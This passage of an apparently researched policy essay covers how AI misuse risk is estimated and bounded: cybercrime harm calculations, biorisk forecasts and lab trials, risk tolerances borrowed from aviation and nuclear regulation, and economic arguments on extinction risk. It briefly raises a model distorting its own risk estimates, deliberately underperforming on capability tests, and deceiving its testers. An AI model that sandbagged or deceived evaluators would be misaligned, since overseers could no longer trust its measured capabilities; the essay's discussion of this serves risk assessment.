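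In tests, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, which is encouraging but doesn't establish which group was right. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, worry about circularity, because the systems estimating the risk are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might even have reason to distort its answers. Human experts at least notice gross errors. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. But that is only one reviewer, and someone who can spot a planted error may still be unable to tell 3% from 5%.

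### What the cyber calculation gives

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the values themselves instead of running an elicitation. For attacks on large companies, they used a success rate of 60% because Mythos Preview completed the 32-step hacking test in 6 of 10 attempts. They calculate that a model this capable would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, or about 14% of the baseline, if any paying customer could use it.

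Most of that sum doesn't depend on the test result. About $49.7 billion comes from the two lowest levels of attacker skill, through attacks such as phishing, email fraud and common malware, and Anterola and colleagues keep those values the same whatever the model scores. They calculate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, would add $55.9 billion, and that a model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion.

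This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a capability threshold from the calculation. Suppose a company tolerates $1 billion of added harm. Even a score of zero on this test leaves the total far above $1 billion, so the company can't work backwards to a safe score. It would need a different test, whose results change the estimate for low-skill crimes such as phishing and fraud.

The total also depends on which attackers AI helps. The general formula, like the invented fraud example, allows AI to improve every attempt. The cyber figures count only the extra attempts that AI makes possible, while existing criminals still succeed at their old rate. Counting the fraud example this way would cut the added harm from $160 million to $60 million (2,000 extra attempts at 3%). If existing criminals at the three lower skill levels also reached the new success rates, the cyber total would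 be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion, with the other inputs unchanged.

Counting AI's help to defenders would lower the estimate. Anterola and colleagues count only the harm that AI enables, not the harm it prevents, although the same models can find and fix weaknesses. They think AI defences are most mature against the low-skill crimes that dominate their total. If those defences cancelled three-quarters of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Two reasonable changes to the method can therefore move the total to as low as about $31 billion or as high as $164 billion, even with the baseline unchanged.

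### How widely the model is released

The next step is to multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues set this factor at 1 for a model that any customer can use over the internet and 2 for a model offered as a free download (one with open weights). Filters that block dangerous requests lower the factor to between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the attackers' skill.

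If the company sells only to customers it has vetted, the factor ranges from 0.001 for beginners to 0.09 for government hackers, who are better at posing as legitimate customers. The factor must apply only to the harm that AI adds. If it applied to all cybercrime, keeping a model inside the company would appear to prevent crimes that happen without the model.

| Terms of release | Added harm a year if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
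|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Any customer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, with filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, which they take from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. The total for release to any customer exceeds $1 billion in every column, and they regard this as their only firm result. The total for release to vetted customers alone stays below $1 billion, but they don't trust this second result because nobody has measured the factors. At the high end of the baseline, that total would exceed $1 billion if the vetting were 1.6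 times as leaky as they assumed.

The calculation is more useful here for giving auditors a target. To cut expected harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level if anybody could use the model. Depending on the baseline, the target lies between about 0.7% and 7%. An auditor could then judge whether a reduction of that size is believable from how many impostors get through the identity checks, how often users defeat the filters and how well the company guards the weights.

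### Stating the uncertainty

A single total doesn't show how much of it is guesswork. In the fraud example, suppose the analysts think the new success rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 5%. With 12,000 attempts, the added harm could then be anywhere from $64 million to $400 million. If each success might also cost anything from $500,000 to $2 million, the range widens to between $32 million and $800 million. A company with a tolerance of $160 million couldn't tell whether the added harm would exceed it.

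Adding up all the worst cases overstates the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Analysts can use the spread of totals to estimate, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion of damage a year. In each round, all the values come from the same expert, so one person's optimism about attempts is not mixed with another's pessimism about success.

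Anterola and colleagues put off this step. The three columns in their results table reflect uncertainty about the baseline only, so the total uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

The simulation also leaves out how much harm varies between successful attacks, because Murray and colleagues ask their experts only for the average. They expect this to understate the total risk where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend calculating the risk from those attacks separately.

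### Why biology has no agreed number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before reaching an estimate. For cybercrime, surveys, breach reports and tests put at least some limits on all three parts of the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero. Nobody has observed a success rate and the harm is hypothetical, so no record of past attacks could show an estimate to be wrong.

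They also found no test that covers the whole process, still separates the best models from the rest, and has support from more than one company. The closest is a series of trials by Anthropic that compare how well people do with and without a model's help. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 helped slightly less. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance.

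Existing tests also concentrate on the stages where information is the main obstacle, and these may matter least. Suppose an attack has two stages, and 80% of attackers get through the first but 2% get through the second. Getting everybody through the first stage raises the overall chance of success from 1.6% to 2%, while doubling the success rate at the second raises it to 3.2%. Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate AI's effect on the hardest stages before anybody sets a limit, but no published study has done this in a form that several companies accept.

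*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the expected harm from attacks by individuals or very small groups that start an epidemic. It assumes that, with AI, the share of science graduates who could do the necessary laboratory work rises by 10 percentage points, and that AI also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. In these, the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

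The estimate of 14,000 deaths has a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is the median, so half of the simulated results exceed it. Expected harm is the average, which is far above the median when a few possible values are enormous. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common lopsided shape, an interval this wide implies an average of more than 50,000 deaths. Analysts who compare a median with a tolerance for expected harm will therefore understate the risk, sometimes by a factor of four or more.

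Even such a wide estimate can settle some decisions. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, so the low end of the range, 1,200 deaths, comes to about $10 billion. That is enough for a company with a tolerance of $1 billion to know it had to act, though a company with a tolerance of $100 billion would learn very little from the estimate. Anterola and colleagues want a trigger that outsiders could audit and eventually enforce, and for that purpose they are right to wait for better evidence.

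### Asking experts directly

Analysts can also ask people for the overall probability instead of estimating each part separately. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

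The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in virology experiments. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, these risks amount to at least 300 and at least 1,500 expected deaths a year. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if models were protected against misuse and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. A company could use these answers to estimate how much risk its safeguards remove, which a test of the model alone would not show.

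The experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, the risk had therefore reached 1.5% at about the time they made these forecasts.

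A laboratory trial then gave a reason to doubt that figure. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks and let about half of them use AI models from the summer of 2025. Among the people with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%. Virologists did worst, with 40% and 30%, although the groups were too small to be sure of this ranking.

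Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners at a laboratory bench. Estimating harm from test scores requires getting both judgements right. But only about nine people in the trial finished all three tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models used are now more than a year old.

Parry and colleagues later surveyed the forecasters again, and 65 responded. Their median estimate of the yearly risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This conditional estimate links evidence to risk more usefully than a benchmark score does, because the forecasters committed to it before seeing the result.

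### Where the calculation goes wrong

Any pathway that analysts leave out counts as zero. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current calculations are lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, and it may be good enough for comparing two safeguards, but it can't show that a risk is acceptable. Engineers sometimes add an allowance for pathways that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues say such an allowance is important but set it to zero to keep their first version simple.

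Rare attacks are the easiest to undercount. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, the two highest levels of attacker skill together add only $0.25 billion a year. The GovAI study *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers only programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It concludes that the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year if AI gave a quarter of moderately skilled attackers the rare ability that such programs require. That is a large assumption, and the survey behind the estimate was only a pilot. But this one kind of attack could clearly add more damage than the broader calculation assigns to the two highest skill levels combined.

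Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If an analyst estimates five quantities and each is 1.5 times too high, the product is 7.6 times too high. Anterola and colleagues found a gap of about this size. They multiplied the probabilities of the separate stages of an attack on a large company and got a success rate of 8.4%, but the 32-step test had given 60% for the same quantity. They report the mismatch and keep the 60% in their total. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion, a modest change only because low-skill crime makes up so much of the total.

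Multiplying the average success rates for each stage of an attack can underestimate the overall success rate, because attackers who pass one stage may be more likely to pass the next. For example, an attack might have five stages and two equally large groups of attackers. Skilled attackers pass each stage 90% of the time, and unskilled attackers 10% of the time. The average success rate for each stage is 50%, so an analyst who multiplies the five averages gets an overall rate of about 3%. The true rate is about 30%, because skilled attackers pass all five stages 59% of the time and unskilled attackers almost never do.

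Analysts can avoid this mistake by asking how likely an attacker is to pass each stage after passing all the earlier ones, as both teams do. But this doesn't account for other connections between quantities. For instance, more people will attempt a crime if it has become easier, which Murray and colleagues leave out. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 quantities have 10 possible connections between them and 10 quantities have 45, so a more detailed calculation quickly needs more information than anybody has.

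The worst connected error would come from the tests. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the scores is too low, and averaging over experts or pathways doesn't help. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once the calculation includes it.

Even an accurate test score may not measure the success rate that the calculation needs. The cyber calculation uses a 50% success rate for existing criminals' attacks on large companies. It converts GPT-5.5's result of 2 out of 10 into a 20% success rate for the new attacks that the model makes possible. But the test measured a model working alone, so it provides little evidence about a criminal who uses the model for some steps and does the rest by hand. Newcomers may still succeed less often than existing criminals because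 they are less competent.

Analysts have to test an expected-harm calculation in parts, because the AI disasters that matter most have not happened and there is no record to check the whole calculation against. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of a cyberattack, and then compare them with the results. They note that a calculation needs revising if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears. According to Jackson and colleagues, such checks will get harder because criminals are starting to use AI in ways that incident reports don't record, and data on attacks without AI will become scarce. A company that wants a reliable baseline should collect that data soon.

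## How to decide what level of risk is acceptable

Selling Heron to checked customers had an expected harm of $18 million, which was acceptable only because the company had already chosen a tolerance of $25 million. If it had chosen $10 million, it would have had to hold Heron back on the same evidence.

People usually set a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk they will accept, in one of three ways. They cap the probability of harm at each level of severity, limit the marginal risk that a new model adds to some baseline, or weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit. The choice of method can change whether a model is released. For example, releasing Heron as a free download would add $100 million of expected harm, which is four times the tolerance. But a company that weighs harm against benefit would still release it if its users gained $150 million a year from it.

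### Ceilings on probability

The best-known ceiling comes from aviation. Regulators expect designers to show that a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, will happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. The ceiling is once in 10 million flight-hours for failures that might kill a few people and once in 100,000 for failures that might injure some.

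Regulators based the one-in-a-billion limit on accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours, came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion flight-hours. The total risk they tolerated was therefore close to the risk passengers already faced.

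The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limit by comparing reactors with other dangers. Under its 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. If the risk from all other causes is one in 2,000 a year, the reactor may add one in 2 million. The commission also uses a target of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's nuclear power stations had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and five cores had melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. The American target didn't apply to most of those reactors, but this record is evidence against any claim that reactors worldwide met it.

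To limit accidents of every size at once, regulators use a curve of frequency against number of deaths, known as an F–N curve. For each number of deaths *N*, it shows how often accidents that kill at least *N* people may happen. Dutch guidance for industrial sites sets the yearly limit at 0.001 divided by *N*²:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
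| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion |

The limit on an accident's yearly probability is inversely proportional to *N*², where *N* is the number of people it would kill, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. Suppose one plant has a yearly chance of 9 in a million of killing 10 people, and another has a chance of 9 in 10 million of killing 100. Both have the same expected deaths, but the first plant is just inside the limit and the second exceeds it ninefold. A government that cared only about expected deaths would use *N* instead of *N*² and treat the two plants alike.

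Heron's developer could add a ceiling of this kind to its $25 million tolerance. If it refused to raise the yearly chance of an attack causing at least $1 billion in damage by more than 1 in 2,000, it could not release Heron even to checked customers, because its analysts put the added chance of a $10 billion attack at 1 in 1,000.

It is difficult to show that an AI model meets such a ceiling. Even a billion hours of operation without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three per billion hours. Aircraft designers avoid such long tests by combining the known failure rates of parts. A trained model has no parts with known failure rates, developers replace it within months, and criminals change their methods when one stops working. Regulators also can't start from an existing rate, as aviation regulators did, because the worst AI disasters have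 never happened.

### Severity without probability

Despite these gaps, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, try to say how much risk is too much. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm, whether gradual or from a single disaster, to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or a society's values. It recommends thresholds in eight areas. For weapons of mass destruction, the threshold is a model "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. For deception, it is a model that can substantially and persistently deceive the people testing it. For economic disruption, it is a system that could displace so many jobs that, without measures such as a basic income, large groups would have no means to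 live.

These are mostly capability thresholds, and the word "substantial" in them implies a tolerance. Raman and colleagues define a substantial increase as more than a detectable one, and suggest that a 10% improvement in a measure such as accuracy might be detectable but not significant. They want developers to act when an increase is substantial instead of waiting until it is "severe". For a model with published weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They leave the probabilities for others to fill in, and some of their sample thresholds use *x*% and *y*% as placeholders.

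Raman and colleagues' most practical advice concerns uncertain test results. A developer can check whether its best estimate is below the threshold, or apply a stricter test and check whether the whole range of plausible values is. Suppose the threshold is 2, and a trial finds that a model makes novices 1.4 times as successful, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.1. The best estimate is below the threshold but the top of the range is above it, so they would want a larger trial. Anthropic's result of 1.97, against a warning level of 2, would fail the stricter test with almost any margin of error.

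California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025, sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be for the risk to be "material", and it doesn't forbid models that pose such a risk. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

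California's definition requires the harm to come from a single incident. Most of the $67.9 billion of added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues calculated would come from huge numbers of small frauds and thefts, which would not meet that definition however large the yearly total. Their comparison of that total with $1 billion applies the law's threshold to a different kind of harm.

Companies have also been more willing to describe the severity of harm than to state its probability. xAI's policy refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from fraud. In their review of company policies, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score for defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost every other company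 scored below 10%. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to its thresholds for misaligned AI, which it called exploratory.

The review also looked for explanations of how each company set its tolerance, such as by consulting outside experts or the public, and found almost none. The scores cover only published policies, so a company may have an unpublished tolerance, but outsiders can't check it.

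### Limits on what a model adds

A limit on marginal risk seems to avoid these problems, since a company only has to show that its model adds little risk. Whether the model meets the limit depends on what the company compares it with. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack was 2% before capable AI existed, rose to 5% with the company's last model, and reached 6% when a competitor released a better one. The company's next model would raise it to 6.5%, and the company has promised to add no more than 1 percentage point.

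| Baseline | Chance of attack in the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without capable AI | 2% | 4.5 points | Hold back |
| The company's last model | 5% | 1.5 points | Hold back |
| The competitor's model | 6% | 0.5 points | Release |

If the competitor's model stays on the market whatever the company does, withholding the new model prevents only half a percentage point of risk. This is a real argument for comparing the two models, but the competitor can use it too for its own next model. Suppose a rule lets every developer exceed the risk of the best available model by a tenth, and somebody releases a model every two months. After three years, 18 releases that all comply with the rule will have raised the risk from 1% to 5.6%.

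Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and expect the growth to be exponential. They object most strongly when developers of open-weight models compare one release with the last. A company can lower the baseline by withdrawing a model it runs on its own computers, but published weights stay in circulation.

Several company policies contain comparisons of this kind. Stelling and colleagues report that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model that matched a dangerous competitor might not reach it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy introduced comparisons with competitors that version 2.0 had not allowed. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had gone ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic promised that it would then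 acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

A fixed baseline solves part of the problem. The company in the table could compare every model with the 2% world and promise that all its releases together would add no more than, for example, 3 percentage points. It would then have to hold back the new model and reconsider the old ones. These clauses exist because a company that kept such a promise while its competitors did not would be at a serious disadvantage.

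### Weighing growth against extinction

Raman and colleagues say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, although they accept that regulators may weigh benefits against lower risks. Some economists and philosophers weigh benefits even against human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the wealth gained so far, but consumption then stops growing.

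The acceptable level of risk depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. Jones first assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of losing it is then as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, and the AI adds 10%, so society should switch it on. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then cancels out the benefit of growth.

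How soon that happens depends on a number that economists call γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling your consumption is worth the same to you whether you are rich or poor. If γ is 2, it is worth half as much to somebody who already has twice as much. The table follows from Jones's assumptions:

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
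|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists commonly use all three values of γ, yet the acceptable risk of extinction ranges from one in three to one in fifty depending on which one is used. The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% a year instead of 1%, the AI would cost 12% of a year's consumption from the start, so society should never switch it on.

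If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2, people should accept a one-off risk of at most one in seven in exchange for unlimited wealth. This is because infinite consumption would raise the value of life only from 6 to 7, on a scale where life today is worth 6. An extra healthy year doesn't lose its value as people get richer, so Jones finds that society should accept much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from ordinary causes.

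The model takes the yearly risk as given, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that it depends on how people build AI. The model also applies a value of life based on small risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, to the death of everyone. And an average of this kind can become meaningless if damages are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme outcomes dominate the average.

### Weighing extinction against longer lives

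The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer life the main benefit. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years. If launching it had a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it would increase life expectancy whenever

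(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait before launching while researchers make the technology safer. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people die, four-fifths of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss from waiting is also about 2 points. The best delay is therefore about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years.

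Bostrom then adds other assumptions, and some results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on them. In the table for a starting risk of 50% with no safety progress, the best policy is to launch immediately if a year of life counts the same whenever it comes. The best policy changes to never launching if people discount the future by 3% a year, and back to launching immediately if life afterwards would be twice as good. More often, the assumptions change the delay by a few years. Overall, Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then, when researchers can study the actual system, pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

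Bostrom chose a death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life if the rate never changes. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years. The exact delay should be somewhat shorter, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the case for hurrying is clearly much weaker.

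Attitudes to risk also matter more than the paper suggests. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26, taken from health economics, to reflect that ten extra years mean less to somebody who already expects to live for centuries. This γ applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's. Applied to plain years, a person with this γ would accept a 40% chance of dying at once to double their remaining life. Somebody who would accept only a 10% chance has a γ of about 0.85. For that person, the highest acceptable risk for launching immediately falls from 97% to about 42%.

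### Whose lives count, and who agreed

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Including them can change the answer. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considers the survival of humanity as a whole. The danger in waiting is then extinction from other causes, which is far less likely in any given year than the death of any one person. If that background risk were 0.1% a year and AI risk fell by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the AI risk was down to about 1%. With Bostrom's 2.5% death rate in place of the 0.1%, the launch would come while the AI risk was still nearly 20%. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk.

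People alive today also have conflicting interests. Suppose a launch would give everyone who survived it 20 more years of life. Someone with 5 years left would gain life expectancy if the risk of dying in the launch were below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25%. Bostrom accepts that old, ill and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and adds that giving priority to the worst-off would favour speed.

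These averages can hide very unequal outcomes. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction could also represent the expected share of the population that dies. The simple calculation therefore treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half the population. Most people would see a moral difference between a danger that everyone shares and a policy that sacrifices some people for others. The nuclear safety goal deals with this by limiting the risk to the people living near the reactor, however many others use its electricity.

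The surgery comparison fails on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation and isn't put at risk by another patient's decision to have one, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, fears that the race to superintelligence could prevent him from reaching 65. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Even so, a gain in average life expectancy doesn't entitle a company to take the risk on everybody's behalf.

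*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by Bengüsu Özcan, compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, where government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable after weighing it against the benefits, and developers must show that their products comply. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. They add that countries may reasonably choose different tolerances, because damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. Different tolerances work for harms that stay within a country's borders, but an epidemic or a loss of control over AI would also reach countries that had chosen a stricter limit.

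## When a fixed limit beats a calculation, and when it does not

Even after a company and its regulator agree on how much harm to accept, they have to decide how much to trust their estimates of that harm. They can calculate a limit from the estimates, or they can set a fixed limit at the safe end of the suspected danger range, as planetary boundaries do. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly for pollution, fisheries and the climate. Each of their results depends on specific assumptions, but a simple hypothetical example illustrates much of what they found.

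### A danger point between 6 and 10

Suppose each unit of AI capability is worth 1 and nobody can build more than 10 units. The danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 10. A developer that passes it takes a one-time loss of 20 but keeps the benefit of the units it has built. The developer must choose its stopping point in advance and will find out only afterwards whether it has passed the danger point.

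Going from 6 to 7 gains 1 but brings a 25% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 5. The same is true of each further unit, so the developer should stop at 6. If crossing meant losing only 2, each unit would gain 1 against an expected loss of 0.5, and the developer should go on to 10.

| Stopping point | Chance of having crossed | Expected result if crossing costs 20 | Expected result if crossing costs 2 |
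|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 25% | 2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 50% | −2 | 7 |
| 9 | 75% | −6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100% | −10 | 8 |

The answer changes when the loss passes 4, which is the benefit per unit (1) times the width of the zone (4). Above that level, the calculation and the safe-end rule agree, so the developer doesn't need a good estimate of the loss as long as it knows the loss is more than 4.

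The benefit matters just as much. If each unit were worth 6, stopping at 6 units would give 36 and going on to 10 units would give 40 (60 minus 20), so a fixed limit of 6 units would forgo 4.

A wider danger zone, which means knowing less about where the danger lies, can make it look better to press on. If the zone ran from 6 to 36 and developers could build that far, one more unit would bring only a 1-in-30 chance of losing 20. The expected loss per unit would be 0.67, and the developer should go all the way. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) reports that Brozovic and Schlenker found a similar pattern for an ecosystem exposed to random shocks. As the shocks become more variable, the best policy at first becomes more cautious. Once they are very variable, holding back hardly lowers the chance of crossing, and the losses from caution outweigh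 its benefits.

### When the analyst has the range wrong

Suppose the danger point could really be anywhere from 6 to 10, but the analyst is sure that it lies between 8 and 10. The developer stops at 8 and expects a safe gain of 8. The true expected result is −2, because half of the possible danger points are below 8. Stopping at 6 would have gained 6, so the mistake lowers the expected result by 8. If the analyst was right, stopping at 6 gives up a gain of 2.

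Let *p* be the probability that the analyst is wrong. Stopping at 6 is better on average if

8*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above 20%. For any other loss *L*, the break-even probability is 4/*L*, so it falls to 4% for a loss of 100 and 0.4% for a loss of 1,000. Hardly anybody can say whether an analyst's chance of being badly wrong is 5% or 15%. But it is often clear that it exceeds 4%. The forecasters who overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory were not careless people.

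In this example, the limit beats only a calculation that leaves out the analyst's own possible mistakes. An analyst who included a 25% chance of being wrong would also stop at 6. But most calculations leave such mistakes out, or include only the ones that are easy to express as a range. A company that wants to release a model also gains from an analysis that puts the start of the danger zone at 8, so a regulator should assume a higher chance of error when the company employs the analyst.

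A margin is a poor choice when the loss from crossing is small. If that loss were 3, the developer that stopped at 8 by mistake would still expect 6.5, more than the 6 it would get by stopping at the safe end.

### Cliffs, slopes and gradual risk

In *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, Pannell (2012) objects to treating an uncertain threshold as a cliff edge, because once a manager allows for all the places where the edge might be, the expected loss rises more like a hill slope. This is correct for the invented example, where a loss of 20 at an unknown point amounts to a steady expected loss of 5 per unit. But that expected loss begins abruptly at 6 and exceeds the benefit per unit from the start, so 6 is still the best place to stop.

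The answer changes if danger points just above 6 are very unlikely and become steadily more likely towards 10. The best stopping point is then 6.4, where the chance of having crossed the danger point is 1% and the expected result is 6.2. The calculation no longer agrees with the safe-end rule, but the developer gains only 0.2 by following the calculation instead of the rule.

In *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, Margolis and Nævdal (2004) work out when it is best to stop exactly where risk begins. A safe minimum standard is a limit that managers of a natural resource refuse to cross, such as the smallest population of an endangered species they will allow. Earlier defenders of such limits had mostly argued either that managers should minimise the worst possible loss or that cost-benefit reasoning stops being legitimate at some point. Margolis and Nævdal asked whether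 ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could also justify a limit.

In their model, pollution does no harm up to a known level. Above it, a catastrophe may happen at any time, and it becomes more likely as pollution rises. Nothing else changes when pollution passes the level, so a brief excursion might do no damage. They find that holding pollution at the level for good is the best policy if the catastrophe would cost at least *A*\* a year, where

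*A*\* = *K* + *M* × *r*(*r* + *δ*) / *λ*

Here *K* is the yearly cost of staying at the limit, *M* the cost of the last unit of yearly emissions that people cut to do so, *r* the interest rate, *δ* the share of the pollution that breaks down naturally each year, and *λ* the rate at which the yearly chance of catastrophe rises just above the limit.

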